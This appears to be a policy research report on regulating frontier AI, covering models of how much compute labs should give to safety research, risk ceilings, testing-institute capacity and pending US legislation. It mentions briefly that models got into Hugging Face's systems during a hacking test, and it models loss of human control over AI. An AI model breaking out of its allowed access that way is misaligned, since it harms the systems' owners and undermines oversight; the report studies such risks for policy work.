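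Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Liability is very flexible because each company decides how much safety work it needs and pays for the harm if it does too little. It suits harms that a court can measure and a company can afford to compensate, but works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody able to sue. Amodei wants both approvals and liability, with companies liable for harm even when they have followed the safety rules.

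Sacks also fears that heavy regulation would let China take the lead. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). AI Futures estimates a similar lead, about four to eight months, but would use part of it for safety. It argues that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that American labs could speed up again if China came close.

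That plan works only if the government can loosen the minimums as quickly as it tightened them and companies can switch chips from serving customers back to training. It also gets harder if the published safety research helps Chinese developers. AI Futures accepts some of that risk, but if only the United States slowed down, it would require labs to publish their safety research and keep the rest of their work secret.

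## Can a share be fixed before anyone knows how well safety research works?

Nobody has measured the value of safety research. A year of it might halve the danger from every later model or hardly change it. In Gan's model of a single frontier lab, this uncertainty makes little difference to the best share of compute for safety research, which weakens the case for waiting before fixing that share by law. The best share depends much more on whether safety research also makes models more capable.

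### A lab with three uses for its chips

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The lab's compute, K, doubles every six months. The lab divides it among capability research (share x), safety research (share s) and customers (share i). Without regulation, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent, and the period lasts 18 months.

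Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

The term φ(F) is how much AI helps its own development, and it rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, a lab that halves its capability research slows by 29 percent rather than half, and finishes after about 22 months. Progress is slow for a year and then very fast, so an unregulated lab covers the second half of the scale in the last three months.

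Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × (½ + ½ × √(s/0.05))

Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns at the 5 percent share needs no compute of its own, because staff learn it from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Nobody knows σ, the productivity of safety research. In the main scenario it is 0.086, so a month of work at the 5 percent share removes about 8 percent of all later danger.

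That danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that this happens, if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up every month. The second is the danger added by each step to a stronger model, which is the same however slowly the lab takes that step. Slower progress therefore means longer exposure to each model, but it also gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

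If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For the unregulated lab, Gan sets this at 75 percent, which is an assumed scenario from the AI Futures Project's worked example and not an estimate. The same example put the risk under careful regulation at about 40 percent. Gan sets σ by treating that lower risk as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and so assumes from the outset that safety research is productive.

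The regulator tries to minimize the risk within two limits. A service budget caps customers' losses, in the main case at 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. A deadline prevents any level of capability from arriving more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

The value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it. If all the extra safety compute comes from the customers' share, that share can therefore fall from 45 to 35.2 percent within the budget, and the safety share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent.

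### Why safety work should come early

With a constant 14.8 percent share, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.68 percent. A lab can lower it further by moving the safety work forward, at the same total cost to customers:

| Schedule, with customers paying | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 75.00% |
| Constant share | 57.68% |
| One change of share | 52.14% |
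| Six stages | 51.14% |
| Twelve stages | 51.01% |

The best schedule that changes the share once gives safety about 26 percent of compute for the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six. It achieves more than four fifths of the improvement from the twelve-stage schedule, which starts by giving safety more than a third of compute and falls to 5 percent by about month 15.

Early work is more effective partly because it lowers the hazard from then on, and three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. By month 12, the lab that started with 26 percent has learned enough to make its hazard 25 percent lower than under the constant share. The difference shrinks to 10 percent by month 18.

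Customers also lose less if the lab moves compute to safety research early. By month 18 the lab has eight times as much compute, and its models give ten times the quality per unit. Customers then lose more than eight times as much from each point of share moved as they would have at the start. Each point adds the same amount of safety knowledge at either time, because learning in the model depends on the share of compute, not the amount. If learning grew with the square root of the amount, the growth of compute would no longer favour early work, but the other reasons for starting early would remain.

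The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late, when stronger models can help with safety research. That help could reverse the result, but only if it is large. In Gan's model, safety work must become more than three times as productive over the period for the safety share to rise relative to the customers' share, and even that may not be enough.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the same question for a 12-month pause in capability research. The best time to pause is at the start, even if safety work later becomes three times as productive. If half of all safety knowledge also goes out of date as models improve, the best time moves to month 9. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start, so a regulator who pauses too early in that case adds fairly little risk.

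All the schedules in the table are also set in advance. Their shares change when models reach stated levels of capability, but not in response to what safety researchers discover. Gan calculated them for a regulator who already knows σ. The difference of almost seven points between a constant share and twelve stages therefore comes entirely from good timing, not from learning.

### Taking the compute from capability research

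The extra safety compute could also come from capability research. At the 14.8 percent share, taking one more percentage point from capability research cuts hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Taking it from capability research also delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days and makes customers wait longer for better models.

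How much customers lose from that delay depends on how many of the capability chips they can use once the period ends. If they can use all of them immediately, their share jumps to 95 percent, so they lose more by waiting than by giving up the compute now. If they can't use more than their original 45 percent, they lose little by waiting, and capability research should give up some compute too. With the main budget, the answer changes when customers can use about 64 percent of compute after the period ends.

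At that budget, the choice of source makes little difference to risk. Letting the twelve-stage schedule cut capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.91 percentage points if customers can't use the freed chips, and by almost nothing if they can. With a budget six times as large, it lowers the probability from 30 percent to 14.5 percent if customers can't use the chips, and to 21 percent if they can.

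The lab's starting split also matters. Gan finds that if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, the lab should reduce that share regardless of how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic may already be past that point. At least 73 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 didn't go to paying customers, but not all of that was for research.

### Thirteen ways safety research might work

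To measure the loss from not knowing how well safety research works, Gan makes the regulator choose a split before it knows which of 13 safety technologies is the real one. One is the main scenario. In others, safety research is a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive, or its productivity triples over the period. Other versions assume that half of the knowledge goes out of date, that learning depends on the amount of compute, that danger continues after the takeoff period, or that safety research also advances capability. The remaining three combine several of these changes.

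The regulator must choose one constant split that stays within the budget and meets the deadline in all 13 cases. Gan checks 11,804 splits and picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret. A split's regret is how many percentage points higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the best of those splits for the technology that turns out to be real.

| | Customers can use all the freed chips | Customers can use none of them |
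|---|---|---|
| Chosen split (capability / safety / customers) | 50 / 14.5 / 35.5 | 41 / 14 / 45 |
| Worst regret without spillover | 0.00 points | 0.15 points |
| Worst regret with spillover | 5.90 points | 4.86 points |

Without spillover, then, a regulator who fixes the split early does almost as well as one who knows how well safety research works. The service budget is the main reason. A given split reduces service to customers by the same amount whether safety research is very effective or nearly useless, because σ affects neither the compute they get nor the date on which better models arrive. The regulator therefore knows in advance which splits fit within the budget. If customers bear the loss, the best of these is the one with the most safety research, provided that the research does some good. When research is weak, each point of share reduces risk by less, but a smaller share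 would still increase the risk.

Low regret doesn't mean low risk. These are the results for the 50 / 14.5 / 35.5 split:

| Safety technology | Risk without regulation | Risk with the chosen split |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75.00% | 58.05% |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% |
| Danger continues at full strength after takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% |

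The regret is zero in all four rows, meaning that no other split Gan checked would have done better within the budget, even where catastrophe is almost certain. Gan checked splits half a percentage point apart, so the comparison excludes the 14.8 percent share that gave a slightly lower risk of 57.68 percent.

The test doesn't cover how large the budget should be. Gan takes the 11.5 percent budget as given, but somebody has to choose it, and that choice depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In the table, the same sacrifice by customers cuts the risk by 17 points in the main scenario but by little more than one point if research is a quarter as productive. A government might accept that sacrifice for the larger reduction but not for the smaller one. The test therefore supports fixing how to divide a given budget before anyone knows how well safety research works, but it gives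 much less support for fixing the budget's size.

### Why spillover matters more than productivity

In the versions with spillover, a unit of compute used for safety advances capability a fifth as much as a unit used for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumed the same rate when it modelled its 25 percent minimum.

The larger loss comes from safety compute that the regulator could have bought but didn't. Safety research can also make models dangerous sooner, but this spillover has a small effect. With the 50 / 14.5 / 35.5 split, it raises the risk only from 58.05 to 58.68 percent.

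With this much spillover, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent speeds up progress by almost 2 percent, so the takeoff period ends about six days early. Customers get better models sooner, and if they can use all the freed chips, this makes up for roughly a third of the service they gave up. A regulator who knew about the spillover would use that saving for more safety research, which would lower the risk by another 5.4 points. A regulator who didn't know couldn't safely do this, because without spillover the larger share would exceed the service budget.

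The productivity of safety research affects what the regulator gains from a given share, while spillover affects what it gives up. If customers can use all the freed chips, finding out whether there is spillover would cut the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The pattern held in 12 variants with different assumptions about, for example, the length of the takeoff period. Regret without spillover never exceeded 1.13 points, while spillover caused regret of 7.2 to 10.7 points.

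This adds to the case for the AI Futures Project's alternative plan, in which auditors estimate how much private safety research improves a lab's models. Gan's regulator lacks that information. But the exact size of the loss depends on treating the service budget as a hard limit. A government that could tolerate going slightly over it would have less reason to hold back.

### What the test leaves out

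The regret figures compare constant splits only with each other, so they don't measure what the regulator loses by keeping the split constant. In the main scenario, the chosen split has no regret, but the twelve-stage schedule would lower the risk by another seven points.

Gan's regulator also either knows the technology or doesn't, so it can't run a trial, get an unclear result and adjust. Real evidence about safety research would probably be noisy and slow to arrive, and gathering it would use some of the compute being divided. The exercise therefore can't show whether a government would do better to start with a 10 percent share and review it after six months.

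The 13 versions all use the same h and k, though in practice nobody knows how dangerous a model of a given ability would be, or whether most of the danger lies in using it or in training the next one. Gan varies these assumptions only for a regulator who knows the safety technology, and in that case they barely change who should pay for the extra compute. It is an open question whether a fixed split would still have such low regret if the regulator knew neither the danger nor the safety technology.

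Rival labs are represented here only by the 12-month deadline, and they never react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed while safety improves at a steady rate that neither controls. Both firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what is safe. Depending on the size of that risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' profits, both firms race, both hold back, or either outcome is possible. Holding back is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while. A lab might therefore feel pressure to abandon a fixed safety share because of what it fears a rival has built, even if nothing about safety research has changed.

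### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a rule that does respond to learning. In their model, a firm scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful, and it can't undo what it has built. People learn about the technology by scaling it up, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care less about the harm than society does, or gain more from success.

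The regulator sets a cap on the technology for each period and adjusts it as evidence arrives. It might cap a lab at 10 units this year, then raise the cap to 30 next year if tests go well or keep it at 10 if they don't. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it ran the firm with only its own information. The firm can stay below the cap without paying a tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including a tax, has a better worst case across everything the firm might know and want. A firm that is more willing than society to take risks would normally go up to the cap. If it stops short, it does so because it sees value in waiting for news that might be bad, and society gains at least as much from that caution as the firm does.

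They also prove that, of the rules that achieve this best worst case, only the adaptive speed limit gives the regulator no reason to replace it later, whatever happens in the meantime. This avoids the time inconsistency that can undermine a lab's promise of compute, so the regulator doesn't have to bind itself to the limit.

The result doesn't determine how much compute safety research should get. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a harmful technology that can become safe over time, for instance through safety research, though this is less likely at larger scales. But in that extension, progress comes with time and doesn't require diverting chips from other uses. The regulator also needs a probability that the technology is harmful, which is hard to agree on for models that don't yet exist. A speed limit could work alongside a safety share, with the limit adjusted as evidence comes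 in and the share used to produce some of that evidence.

### What a risk ceiling needs to know

A ceiling on risk also adapts, because a lab has to slow down until its hazard is low enough. Gan compares a ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month, shared by three companies, with fixed minimum shares that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety. Both delay the lab by 12 months if safety research is as productive as in the main scenario. They behave very differently if it isn't:

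| Productivity of safety research | Delay, fixed shares | Delay, ceiling | Change in risk, fixed shares | Change in risk, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 12 months | 12 months | −58.6 points | −10.5 points |
| Half | 12 months | 25 months | −34.7 points | +6.6 points |
| A quarter | 12 months | 52 months | −15.3 points | +20.1 points |

With fixed shares, the dates are certain but the risk varies with how well safety research works. A ceiling fixes the monthly hazard, so the delay varies instead. When safety research is weak, the lab has to stay under the ceiling for so long that the total risk can rise even though the monthly hazard is low.

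These figures depend on Gan's choice to reset the risk without regulation to 75 percent in every row, which means that rows with weaker safety research also have less dangerous models. If the models are equally dangerous in every row, halving the productivity of safety research raises the unregulated risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling then lowers it to 88.1 percent. But the delay is even longer, at almost 33 months, so the ceiling misses the 12-month deadline under both calculations. Fixed shares can fail too. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points because the lab spends longer with dangerous models.

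A government that wants to promise both the ceiling and the deadline first has to know something about how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it almost six times. Even if the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months in the main scenario, or about 17 months in total. The lab has 30 months, including 12 months of permitted delay after 18 at full speed. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the main scenario, the government can't keep both promises under any rule.

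Gan shows that a plan fixed in advance can keep both. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original path of capability research with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent, and give the rest to safety. This works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the main scenario's, and at 69 percent the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Nobody has shown whether any plan would work between 57 and 69 percent.

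Customers would get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the government could show that safety research is at least as productive as in the main scenario, seven and a half months of safety work at the start would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Evidence about productivity would therefore reduce customers' loss by about two thirds here, although it barely changes the best way to divide a fixed service budget.

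## How is capacity for testing AI models planned?

When a new danger appears, an institute can redirect some parts of its testing capacity within days and others hardly at all.

Take an institute that has planned a year of hacking tests and learns in March that a new model is unexpectedly good at designing toxins. Its position would be roughly this:

| Part of testing capacity | How quickly it can move to the new danger | What holds it up |
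|---|---|---|
| Compute | Days, if the chips are general-purpose | Runs already booked, security rules |
| Staff | Weeks for software engineers, but hackers can't become toxicologists | Hiring and vetting |
| Model access | As soon as the developer agrees | Agreements that cover only certain tests |
| Time | The institute can't add any | The developer's release date |
| Prepared tests | Months, because most hacking tests are no use for toxins | Specialists must write and check new ones |

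The institute can therefore decide late how to use its compute, but it has to arrange specialists and access early. Governments can be slow to hire. The US government launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit cybersecurity talent, but had hired only 10 people through it by late May, according to Defense One (2026).

An institute can also get outsiders to prepare tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it developed through a partnership with the US government's testing centre. This saves the centre's staff some work, though they still have to run the test and judge the results.

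### Public institutes and outside reviewers

The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has about $15 million this year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every seven hours in the first half of 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, $10 million of that is an appropriation from Congress, and the rest is half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. A third of the budget is therefore temporary.

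Transformer puts the UK AI Security Institute's funding at just under $90 million, almost six times that amount, and its staff at more than three times the US centre's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, leaves out the loan and says the centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the UK budget, which implies about $80 million. The two accounts roughly agree, and they suggest that the UK institute has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee as the US centre, some of which could pay for compute or contractors.

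Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the US centre has voluntary agreements to test models before release, with a focus on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. The centre signed early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CIO Dive reports that it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, although the government later took the announcement down. The centre also tests foreign models. The UK institute works more closely with the rest of its government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

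According to Transformer, the safety documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This is only weak evidence that the US centre's tests were worse, because the companies chose what to list and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its own assessments in June.

The US centre's results also seem to have had little effect on decisions. The centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, but Transformer attributes that decision mainly to a contest among the president's advisers. A test has no option value if its result won't change what anyone does. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, partly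 to bring them closer to decisions. ABC News reports that critics fear politicians could alter or mute the findings, while others hope the move will bring more money.

The centre has struggled to get more money. A draft bill would have authorized $100 million for it, but a House rule capped the amount in a later bill at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress tends to act in short bursts after something alarming happens. If he is right, the money will arrive after the danger has appeared, and the centre will then need months to hire people.

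In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a tender worth about €9 million for testing help from outside government, divided into six lots. Five were for particular kinds of risk, such as hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The sixth was for software to test AI agents on many kinds of task. The Commission thus fixed the purpose of most of the contracts in advance but left one that it could use for risks the other five did not cover.

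METR, which is not a government body, reviews labs using information they agree to share. It received internal data for its November 2026 assessment of how fast AI was improving at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could use the redacted evidence to reach its conclusion, but other testing bodies can't use it to plan.

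### What Executive Order 14409 sets aside

The US government has reserved a period of access to test AI models, but only for hacking ability and only if developers agree. President Trump created this arrangement on June 2, 2026, by signing the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".

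Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The administration has gone further in practice by delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

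The length of the access period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Because the order sets only a maximum, a developer can offer less time for a simple model, but testers have no right to an extension when a model is difficult to test.

The order also doesn't provide new money for the tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to develop the benchmarks. The Service adds that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

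The criteria for a covered frontier model are already narrow enough to exclude a model that is poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. The US centre could still test such a model under its own agreements, but the 30-day period wouldn't apply.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She would add assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have the necessary technical staff and secure facilities, so the government could expand its testing capacity faster than it could by hiring. But these staff probably have other defence work, and the government would have to decide which work could wait.

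### Tests by calendar, release or capability

Labs have used both dates and events to decide when to test models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements made after training. Version 3.0, from February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 relies more on events, such as the release of a new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, or an update that proves unexpectedly capable.

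Testing on a fixed schedule makes staff and compute easier to plan, but it can leave long gaps. If a lab reports every six months and a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any time, the ability will exist for an average of three months before the next report. Tests triggered by a release avoid some of this delay, but they miss harm a model does while in use inside the lab. For example, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test that involved no release.

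A capability trigger follows the danger more closely, but someone has to notice the capability first. The institute therefore needs a quick test that it can run often, and a team that is free to follow up on alarming results. If it has assigned everyone to scheduled work, the follow-up will have to wait.

It is hard to forecast how often capability gains would trigger new tests, because the pace of progress can change. METR found that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled, and thinks most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with research. At the doubled pace, an institute that tests after each step in capability would have to test about twice as often. An institute that tests every six months would run no extra tests, but each test would have to cover about twice as much progress.

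The institute that reserved 138 evaluator-weeks for an expected need of 100 would be 62 weeks short if the pace of progress doubled and its need doubled too. Its normal distribution put the chance of needing 200 weeks or more at only about 1 in 2,300, because it allowed for the usual variation around an average but not for a change in the average itself.

The institute might also have planned too little testing capacity if it had relied on the lab. In a separate review, METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. But METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and faster progress doesn't always require proportionally more tests. For example, a lab could combine several improvements into a single release, and the institute could test them together.

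### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

A bill now before Congress would require assessments both on a fixed schedule and when set triggers are met, with private organisations supplying most of the capacity. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026. It would require "very large" frontier developers to hire a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. A company is very large if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

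Under the July text, the assessor would judge whether the developer's measures against catastrophic risks were adequate, including risks from models the developer used only internally. The assessor would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. If new information or capabilities invalidated an earlier report's conclusions, the assessor would have seven days to file a supplement. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

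To get a licence, an assessor would have to explain how it would keep its methods current, and it would lose the licence if technology made them obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, praises the bill for not writing one test method into law. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that private specialists have more capacity than the government, which would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent.

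This gives assessors a reason to update their methods, but a regulator would find it hard to carry out the threat while there were few assessors. Suppose three assessors of equal size are each busy 60 percent of the time. If one loses its licence and the other two take over its work, they will each be busy 90 percent of the time. A regulator might tolerate outdated methods to avoid causing a shortage.

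The bill partly anticipates a shortage at the start. Developers wouldn't have to hire an assessor until a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. But that year would begin for every company even if the assessor had room for only one. If five companies qualified, the other four would have a year to find another assessor, after which they could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The fines would make companies willing to pay more, which should attract new assessors. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. This protection should attract assessors too, but it would weaken one of their reasons to be careful.

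The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of licensed assessors and their capacity to meet demand. The first report would be due a year after the law passed. If the government took nine months to license the first assessor, companies would have to hire one within 21 months of the law passing, so Congress would get its first warning of any shortage about nine months before that deadline.

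The annual report is a useful check, but it would not trigger any automatic action under the bill. The Office would have to measure assessors' capacity, but the bill requires recommendations only on their independence from the AI industry. If the report showed that five companies needed assessors and only two could get one, Congress could still leave the requirement and the funding unchanged.

The bill has changed since July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was adding audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Those audits would increase demand for assessors who understand AI research, whom labs also compete to hire. Trahan has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

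### Delays or untested models

A shortage of testing capacity can delay models or leave some untested, depending on the rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with two rivals, including the MONITOR Act. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would need approval before release, so a shortage of testers would create a queue. The FRONTIER Act's July text doesn't make developers wait for an assessor's report, so they could release some models before anyone outside had tested them. Executive Order 14409 has a similar effect because developers don't have to wait beyond the agreed access period.

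Consider a team that takes four weeks on average to test a model, and so can test 13 models a year. If only 5 arrive, it looks overstaffed, and with 10 it still appears to have enough time. But models don't arrive evenly, and some tests overrun. If u is the share of the team's time that the incoming work would fill, and both arrivals and test lengths vary at random in the way simple queueing models assume, then

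average wait = 4 weeks × u / (1 − u)

If no model can wait, the team instead misses a share of them equal to u / (1 + u). With 10 models a year, u is 10/13. The table compares the two rules and adds the case of a second team:

| | Average wait if every model must be tested | Models untested if none can wait |
|---|---|---|
| One team, 5 models a year | 2.5 weeks | 28% |
| One team, 10 models a year | 13.3 weeks | 43% |
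| Two teams, 10 models a year | 0.7 weeks | 14% |

When the number of models doubles, the average wait becomes more than five times as long, though the queue would take a year or more to build up. Adding a second team cuts the wait to less than a week. If every model must be tested, each team is then busy only 38 percent of the time, so a budget office could easily conclude that one is unnecessary.

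Developers reasonably fear that a slow government will hold up useful products, which helps explain why some wanted a 14-day access period. People worried about dangerous models also have good reason to fear that a short or voluntary review will miss them. Extra testing capacity addresses both problems, whereas changing the length of the review reduces one and makes the other worse. But a second team isn't much help if both teams lack the same specialist.

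The two kinds of failure also affect different people. A delay mostly hurts the developer and its customers, who know about it and can complain, while an untested model can harm people who never heard of the test and may not find out it was skipped. Policymakers will probably hear more about delays, so complaints are a poor guide to how much testing capacity they need.

The SAFE AI Act, the third bill in Hashim and colleagues' comparison, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external use. This would largely solve the problem of access. But if each group of evaluators worked at only one company, the government would lose the benefit of a shared reserve, because idle evaluators at one lab couldn't help at another. The government could rotate some evaluators between labs if they had clearance at both. Most of the bill's measures would take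 18 months to come into effect.

Private capacity will be tested sooner, because the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors under the voluntary accord signed in September. An independent committee that will assess compliance is due to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Six companies signed the accord, so several could seek auditors in the same few weeks. If they compete for the same few auditors, some may accept more work than they can do well.

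### How quickly tests age

An institute can save time during a short access period by preparing tests in advance, but the tests may be out of date when it needs them. Evaluators can learn little about the differences between models from a test once all the models score close to zero or close to 100 percent. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve completely, in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in a run that ARC Prize verified, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

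That run used software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent, almost 30 points lower. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but a similar gap in a hacking test could lead an institute to underestimate what attackers could do with better software. The institute would need engineers to improve the setup for each new model, even if none of the questions changed.

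OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software problems, had lost its value for other reasons, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Scores could therefore reflect memorization or errors in the tests.

The tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But outsiders also can't check the tests for errors. If a test scored successful attacks as failures, a dangerous model could appear safe, and only the few people with clearance could notice.

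Tests for dangerous capabilities can also fail before models reach the highest scores, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. An institute that replaces a quick test with a laboratory study should expect the study to take longer and cost more.

### Specific tests or general skills and tools

The faster tests become outdated, the more an institute gains from resources that help it make new ones, such as engineers who can adapt a test to a new model, secure computers, and software that runs many kinds of test. The UK institute released such software, Inspect, in 2024, and other testers can use it without paying to build their own.

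Suppose a new test costs 10 units. A set of general tools costs 30 and reduces the cost of each later test to 6, so it pays for itself after seven and a half tests. An institute that covers four dangers with one test each, and replaces each test every two years, needs two new tests a year and takes almost four years to recover the cost of the tools. If tests last only eight months, as ARC-AGI-3 did, the institute needs six a year and recovers the cost in 15 months.

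General tools also keep some of their value when the danger changes. If the institute spends 40 units on four hacking tests and the next danger is in chemistry, it may be able to reuse very little of them. If it instead spends 30 on tools and 6 on one hacking test, it has 4 left and needs only 2 more to make a chemistry test. But in the meantime it would have only one hacking test, and might miss a danger that the other three would have caught.

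The calculation assumes that general tools will stay useful, but a new kind of model may need new software too. Software also can't judge whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work. For the most serious dangers, an institute probably needs to keep a few specialists on staff even in years when they have little to test, because it can't hire and vet replacements within 30 days.

An institute also needs some finished tests, including a few that it repeats unchanged so that it can compare successive models. If it had spent everything on tools and engineers, it would have no test to run on the first day of a 30-day access period and might need most of the month to write one.

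## How do governments divide computing time among users and countries?

A government that owns a supercomputer has to decide how much computing time to promise to large projects and how much to keep for future requests. The US Department of Energy is a useful case because its computing centres publish both the time they promised users and the time users received. Its two fastest machines open to outside researchers are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The centres measure time in node-hours, where a node is one of the linked computers that make up a machine. Frontier has 9,856 nodes.

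### Sixty, thirty and ten percent

The department divides each machine's time among three programmes (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). INCITE, a yearly competition for very large projects in any field, gets up to 60 percent. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which favours the department's own priorities, gets 30 percent. The directors of the two centres award the remaining 10 percent at their discretion. The ALCC share can shrink, since DOE allots it 10 to 30 percent in its *Call for Proposals*.

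| | INCITE | ALCC | Director's discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Projects too large for other machines | Energy missions, national emergencies, new users | Preparing for INCITE, the laboratories' own partnerships |
| Who chooses | The centres' managers, after peer review | Department officials, after peer review | The centre's director |
| Length of award | 1 to 3 years, renewed annually | 1 to 3 years, renewed annually | Usually up to a year |
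| From deadline to first use | 7.5 months | 5 months | No deadline |

A team that missed the INCITE deadline of June 15, 2026 would wait until early 2028 for INCITE time, if the next round keeps the same calendar. It could start under ALCC in July 2027. If it needed time sooner, only the discretionary pool could provide it.

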